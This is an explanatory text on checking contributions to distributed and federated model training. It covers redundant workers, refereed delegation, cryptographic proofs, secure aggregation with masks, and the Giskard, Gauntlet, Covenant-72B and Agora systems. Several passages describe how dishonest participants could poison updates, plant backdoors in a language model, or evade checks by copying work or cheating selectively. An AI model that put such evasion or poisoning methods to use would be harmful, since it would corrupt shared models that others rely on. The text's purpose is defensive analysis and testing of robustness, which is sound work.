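An operator without a trusted machine for recomputation can give every batch to several workers and compare their results. Two workers are enough to reveal a disagreement, and with three the operator can take the majority's answer. But with three workers per batch, 63 workers process only as many batches as 21 would without the duplication.

The majority can also be wrong. If a tenth of the workers are dishonest and cooperate, and each batch goes to three workers chosen at random, dishonest workers are the majority in 2.8% of batches. With five workers per batch, this falls to 0.9%. Workers must not know who else has their batch, because dishonest ones could then avoid detection by cheating only when they are sure of a majority.

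Refereed delegation needs only two workers and a trusted referee, as long as at least one worker is honest. Both workers run the same training steps and record a fingerprint of the model after each one. If their final results differ after 32 steps, the referee compares the fingerprints from halfway through. If those match, the workers first diverged in the second half; otherwise, they diverged in the first. The referee keeps halving the range this way, finds the first step where they differ after five comparisons, and reruns only that step. Honest workers' results must match bit for bit, because otherwise rounding differences would look like cheating.

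Neither arrangement suits hospitals that can't share their records, and neither detects poisoned data.

### Proving the computation

A worker can use a cryptographic proof to show that it ran the agreed program, without revealing its data. The worker first publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint that fixes its dataset without disclosing it. It then sends its gradient with a proof that the gradient came from running the program on the committed data and the current model. The server can check the proof much faster than it could repeat the computation.

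A proof that a gradient was computed correctly from committed data would catch any made-up vector, even from a hospital with private records. It would not catch false records, because a hospital can commit to data with inverted labels and then compute a correct gradient from it. The proof also requires the program to use whole numbers instead of the usual floating-point arithmetic. The main obstacle is that producing the proof takes many times as much computation as the gradient. For large models, recomputing randomly chosen gradients takes far less computation wherever the data can be shared.

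### An all-reduce whose members check each other

Volunteers who train without a server have to check contributions themselves. The tests of combined chunks described earlier, from Gorbunov and colleagues' *Secure Distributed Training at Scale*, catch a machine that combines correct gradients wrongly. To catch one that sends a wrong gradient, the system also recomputes some gradients at random. A public random number determines which examples each machine must use. At each step, a few randomly chosen machines recompute other machines' gradients instead of contributing their own, and the group expels any machine whose gradient was wrong. The machines generate the random numbers together, so none can predict or choose which machines are checked.

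If two of 64 machines check two others at every step, the group loses about 3% of its computing power, and each machine is checked in about 3% of steps. A machine that cheats 50 times then has about a 20% chance of escaping detection. If a quarter of the machines belong to the same attacker and approve each other's work, the chance rises to about 31%. Until a check catches the cheating, the system relies on its limit on distant vectors to contain the damage.

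### How masks hide an update

All of these checks except the cryptographic proof require the server to see each worker's vector. In federated learning, that can expose private data. Antipov (2026), in *80% чужих текстов удалось прочитать без доступа к оригиналам*, reports an experiment that recovered up to 80.2% of clients' sentences word for word from model updates.

Secure aggregation therefore hides individual updates behind random masks that cancel in the sum. Suppose clients A, B and C have updates of 2, 5 and −1, which add up to 6. Each pair agrees on a secret random number: 40 for A and B, 7 for A and C, and 13 for B and C. One client in each pair adds the number and the other subtracts it.

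| Client | True update | Masks | Value sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | +40 +7 | 49 |
| B | 5 | −40 +13 | −22 |
| C | −1 | −7 −13 | −21 |
| Sum | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The server gets the correct sum, but it can't learn anything about A's update from 49. In practice, clients round their updates to whole numbers and do the arithmetic modulo a large number, so that it wraps around like hours on a clock and every masked value is equally likely.

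If C drops out after the clients have agreed on masks, its masks no longer cancel. The server computes 49 − 22 = 27, but the updates of A and B add up to 7. To prepare for this, each client splits the secrets behind its masks into shares and gives one share to each of the other clients.

Shamir's method splits a secret into shares using a random curve. To hide the number 5 so that any two shares reveal it, a client can choose the line 5 + 3z and give out its heights at z = 1, 2 and 3, which are 8, 11 and 14. Any two of these points determine the line and therefore its height at z = 0, which is the secret, but a single point is compatible with any height there. Real systems again use clock arithmetic, and they use higher-degree curves to require more shares for recovery. If enough clients remain, they can combine their shares to remove the masks of those that left.

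The same masks prevent the server from checking individual updates. If C adds an error of 1,000, it sends 979 instead of −21, and the sum becomes 1,006. The server may notice that the sum is absurd, but it can't tell which client caused it. The median of the masked values is −21, which is meaningless. The server also can't limit the length of an update it can't read. It could ask clients to limit their own updates, but a dishonest client would ignore the request.

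Masking groups of clients separately lets the server compare the groups' sums. With 1,000 clients in 100 groups of ten, the server gets 100 sums and can apply a robust rule to them. But ten dishonest clients can corrupt up to ten of the 100 sums, and each client's update is hidden among only ten updates instead of 1,000.

### Checking an update without seeing it

A client can also prove that the length of its hidden update is at most C. It commits to the update and sends a zero-knowledge proof that the squares of the entries add up to at most C², which reveals nothing else about them. Then b dishonest clients out of n can shift the average by at most 2bC/n, the same bound as when the server clips the vectors itself. Proving the length takes much less computation than proving that the whole gradient was computed correctly, but the check still accepts a made-up vector within the limit.

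*EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) was an early system of this kind. Clients divide their updates into shares, and the other clients jointly check a proof about each update without seeing it. The sum includes only updates that pass. With 100 clients, 10 of them sending poisoned updates, training a digit classifier took 2.4 seconds per round and reached the same accuracy as training without an attack. That is fast enough for a small model, but rounds take longer as the number of clients or parameters grows.

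Computing a whole robust rule on hidden values is harder, because rules such as the median and the trimmed mean require sorting or comparing the values. *Giskard* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) avoids sorting by finding the median through a series of counts. For each parameter, the system picks the midpoint of a range, every participant reports whether its value is at or below that midpoint, and the system adds up the answers in secret. The count shows which half of the range contains the median, and the system repeats the process in that half.

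In the earlier example of ten workers, nine honest values lie between 0.8 and 1.2, and the tenth worker acts as if its value were −19. The range is −2 to 2. The median is at or below any number for which at least six workers answer yes.

| Number asked about | Workers that answer yes | Median must lie between |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 and 2 |
| 1 | 7 | 0 and 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 and 1 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 and 1 |
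| 0.875 | 2 | 0.875 and 1 |

After nine questions, the range is less than 0.01 wide and ends at 1.0, the correct median. The false worker can change each count by at most one, because the system checks in secret that every answer is 0 or 1 and counts anything else as 0.

Participants add the answers in small committees arranged in a tree. Shares made by Shamir's method can be added without revealing the secrets. For example, adding shares of 5 to shares of 2 gives shares of 7. Each committee can therefore produce shares of its total without learning any single answer. Touat and colleagues also add random noise to every count, so that the published result reveals little about any one participant. The noise matters because the text-recovery attack Antipov reports worked on updates the server had already averaged.

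The noise makes the method better suited to large groups. With one parameter, nine questions and a privacy budget of 1 (in Touat and colleagues' units), each count is typically off by about 2, which would often change the answer with ten participants. Dividing the same budget among a million parameters makes the noise a thousand times as large. An error of about 2,000 is small in a count of a million participants but would ruin a count of 1,000.

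In earlier systems without a server, the busiest participant's communication load grew at least in proportion to the number of participants. In Giskard, it grows only with a power of the logarithm of that number. Touat and colleagues tested networks of up to a million participants and found that the busiest participant communicated nearly a thousand times less than with the closest alternative. Giskard was about as robust as existing rules.

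However, the system works only if fewer than a quarter of the participants are dishonest, whereas an ordinary median can withstand almost half. The security proof also assumes that the attacker chooses which machines to control before the protocol starts. The participants draw the committees once and keep them, so an attacker who could break into machines of its choice later might target one committee. Because the system computes a median, it also has the median's weaknesses against small shifts and unusual but honest data.

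### Scoring strangers: Gauntlet

Several projects have trained language models with volunteers whom the organisers did not select. The training data are public, so privacy does not prevent the organisers from checking contributions, but anyone can join under any number of names. Some projects also pay participants, which gives people a reason to send plausible updates without doing the work.

Lidin and colleagues built Gauntlet, a payment system on Bittensor, a blockchain that pays participants in tokens. They used it to train a 1.2-billion-parameter model over 20,000 rounds, and anyone could register. A machine called a validator scores the updates. Each round, it picks five participants at random and measures how much each one's pseudo-gradient lowers the loss on random text. For this test, the validator takes a smaller step than training does, because a single participant's update is noisier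 than the average.

These scores vary widely from round to round, even for a participant that always does the same thing, but the ranking within a round is more consistent. Gauntlet therefore treats each round as a match between five players and updates their ratings with OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games.

A participant could copy someone else's update and get a good score without doing any work. To prevent this, Gauntlet assigns different text to each participant and tests whether the participant's update improves the model more on that text than on random text. A copied update should improve both about equally. The validator records +1 for a pass and −1 for a fail and keeps a running average μ, which rises towards 1 for participants that train on their own text and stays near zero for copiers. The participant's score is μ times its rating, so a copier scores low even if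 the copied update is excellent. A participant could still try mixing a copied update with a little training on its own text.

The validator runs less computationally demanding checks on more participants. It tests whether each update arrived on time and in the right format, and compares two values from each block of the participant's parameters with its own to estimate how many steps the participant's model has fallen behind. Every failure multiplies μ by 0.75, so five in a row reduce it to less than a quarter of its previous value. These checks catch broken or outdated machines, but an attacker can keep an up-to-date model and still send a harmful update.

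Payment rises with the square of the score's distance above the lowest score, so a participant twice as far above it as another gets four times as much. This encourages people to pool their GPUs into one strong account instead of registering many weak ones. The software takes the vectors from the 15 participants with the highest scores, rescales them to the same length so that none can dominate by being very large, and averages them with equal weights.

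After averaging, the software keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every parameter up or down by the same amount. This limits the size of a step but can magnify a small error. If the vectors from 14 honest participants add up to +0.03 for some parameter and an attacker sends −0.05, the sum is −0.02, and the parameter takes a full step in the wrong direction.

The selection also depends on past behaviour. If 25 participants are active and the validator scores five per round, each has a one-in-five chance of being scored. An update from a highly rated participant can therefore enter the average untested. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious participant may go undetected, and that a single bad update can get through before the participant's score falls.

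Lidin and colleagues tested the scoring with two simulated participants, neither of which was trying to harm the model. One trained on twice as much data as the default, and the other paused for three rounds and continued from an outdated model. The first quickly received a higher rating and the second a lower one. They also write that equalising the lengths greatly reduced the effect of Byzantine participants, but they give no figures for this.

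The finished model did about as well as one trained centrally with Adam for the same number of steps. Both scored 51.0% on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. The volunteers' run may have used more data, since the organisers could only estimate its total at between 100 and 200 billion tokens, compared with 120 billion for the central run.

Participants must trust the validator, much as they must trust the server in federated learning. Several validators can score participants, and each must deposit tokens that it may lose for dishonesty. But in this run, only the validator with the largest deposit supplied the saved models and the list of participants whose contributions would be averaged.

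### Covenant-72B

The same approach later produced a much larger model. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, March 2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens over ordinary internet connections. Anyone could take part without approval, but participants were expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs, which limited participation to people with access to expensive hardware.

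Each participant trained for 30 local steps, about 20 minutes, and then sent a compressed pseudo-gradient. The compression kept the 64 largest values in every block of 4,096 and stored each in two bits, which made the message more than 146 times smaller. Participants saved what they had left out and added it to later updates. Exchanging the updates took about 70 seconds, so the GPUs were busy 94.5% of the time.

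Each participant processed about 12 million tokens per round. Repeating that work to check it would have taken eight B200 GPUs another 20 minutes. Gauntlet's loss test avoided this by running the model only on small batches. The validator chose up to 20 participants per round, and the software scaled their updates relative to the median length before averaging them. If all 20 updates had the same length C, one dishonest participant could have shifted the average by at most a tenth of C.

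On average, 24.4 participants sent updates in each round, and 16.9 had their updates included in the average. The organisers kept more participants active than they needed so that spare ones could replace any that left. The validator also removed updates that looked poor or dishonest, such as apparent copies. The averages don't show how many updates were excluded for each reason. At least 70 different participants contributed over the whole run.

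The table compares the result with two centrally trained models of similar size.

| Test | Covenant-72B | K2, 65 billion parameters | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 67.1% | 65.5% | 65.6% |
| Science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 56.8% | 53.8% | 57.4% |
| Everyday reasoning (HellaSwag) | 80.6% | 82.9% | 84.3% |
| Resolving pronouns (WinoGrande) | 75.9% | 76.4% | 80.4% |

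LLaMA 2 dates from 2023 and was trained on nearly twice as many tokens, so we can infer little from the comparison about today's best models. The comparison is still good evidence that strangers can train a large model together. The experiments measured quality, speed and participation, but not how the system responds to deliberately harmful updates.

### Agora and CrowdGPT

Agora, from the company Pluralis, also accepts volunteers but relies more on controlling what they can do. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes the system's main run, published in July 2026. Over 40 days, 330 volunteer machines, mostly with consumer GPUs, helped train a model with 8.6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens.

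The model was too large for one consumer GPU, so Agora divided its layers into seven consecutive stages. Each worker held a copy of one stage. Coordinating programs sent every example through one worker per stage and then passed the gradients back along the same route. Volunteers could work only on the five middle stages, while Pluralis ran the first and last.

New machines had to pass a check that they were running the official software and had a fast enough connection. A machine that joined with an outdated model then spent 400 steps receiving averaged parameters without contributing, and another 100 steps computing gradients for its own optimizer while its parameters still had no weight in the average. This prevented newcomers from pulling the other machines' models back towards an old version.

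Workers in the same stage averaged their parameters and did not share their gradients. Every 20 steps, they exchanged a different 5% of the parameters. Only machines run by Pluralis computed the averages, so a volunteer could not alter a sum on its way to others. Avraham and colleagues give reliability as the reason, since a volunteer that left during an exchange would have disrupted it.

The average weighted each worker by the number of examples it had processed, as reported by the worker's own software. A modified program could therefore overstate the count to gain influence, like the dishonest clients described earlier. The software check at entry is meant to keep such programs out.

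Dividing a model into stages creates another place for errors to enter. If a worker in the third stage returns random numbers for a training example, honest workers in later stages compute their gradients from false inputs, and the gradients that flow back to honest workers in the first two stages are wrong too. Comparing workers within one of these other stages would not reveal who caused the error.

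Agora's software shuts a worker down if its gradients contain undefined numbers or if it misses two of its last three averaging rounds. These rules run on the volunteer's own machine, so they catch faults but can't stop someone who has changed the program. Pluralis wrote that checking the software in Node-0, Agora's predecessor, was "a weak form of verification". A worker could, in its example, send random gradients because they take less work to produce than correct ones. Pluralis said that defences against Byzantine workers and checks on each stage should eventually follow.

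Agora coped well with machines that failed or disappeared, though these are much easier to handle than machines that send plausible false values. Volunteers joined 669 times and left 607 times, yet the loss stayed close to that of a centralized run. The system processed 63% as many tokens per unit of computing power as a cluster of Nvidia H100 GPUs. In tests with a one-billion-parameter model, training tolerated tenfold differences in machine speed. Training got worse only when fewer than about 85% of workers completed the averaging, and it recovered once the failing workers were gone.

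The model card for *Crowd-v1*, from the newer community project CrowdGPT, describes an untrained model with about 658 million randomly initialized parameters. The card gives checksums for the starting files and the random seed that produced them, so participants can check that they all start from the same model. These checks protect participants from an altered download but don't protect the shared model from a participant's bad update, and the card describes no method for screening updates.

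### Training success and resistance to attack

Covenant-72B and Agora are strong evidence that open training can work, because both produced useful models even though participants kept joining and leaving. They are much weaker evidence that open training can resist attacks. A good final model shows that no attack ruined the training, but nobody knows how many participants tried to do harm or how skilled they were. A backdoor would leave the test scores almost unchanged, and a small constant shift might lower them by no more than a poor choice of learning rate.

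Payment also attracts people who want tokens without doing the work. They have to send updates that score well, and a test based on loss and assigned text is designed to catch them. But someone who wants to plant a backdoor can do all the assigned work, collect the payment, and also train on poisoned examples.

An operator can measure how well the system resists dishonest participants by running its own in a copy of the system. These should send small shifts, updates with a backdoor, copied work and false counts, and the validator's operators should not know which accounts are tests. Suppose the system catches all of 60 independent attempts of one kind. If 5% of such attempts escaped on average, the probability of catching all 60 would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%, so the true escape rate is probably below 5%. The operator needs a separate set of attempts for each kind of attack and should repeat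 the test when the scoring rules change.
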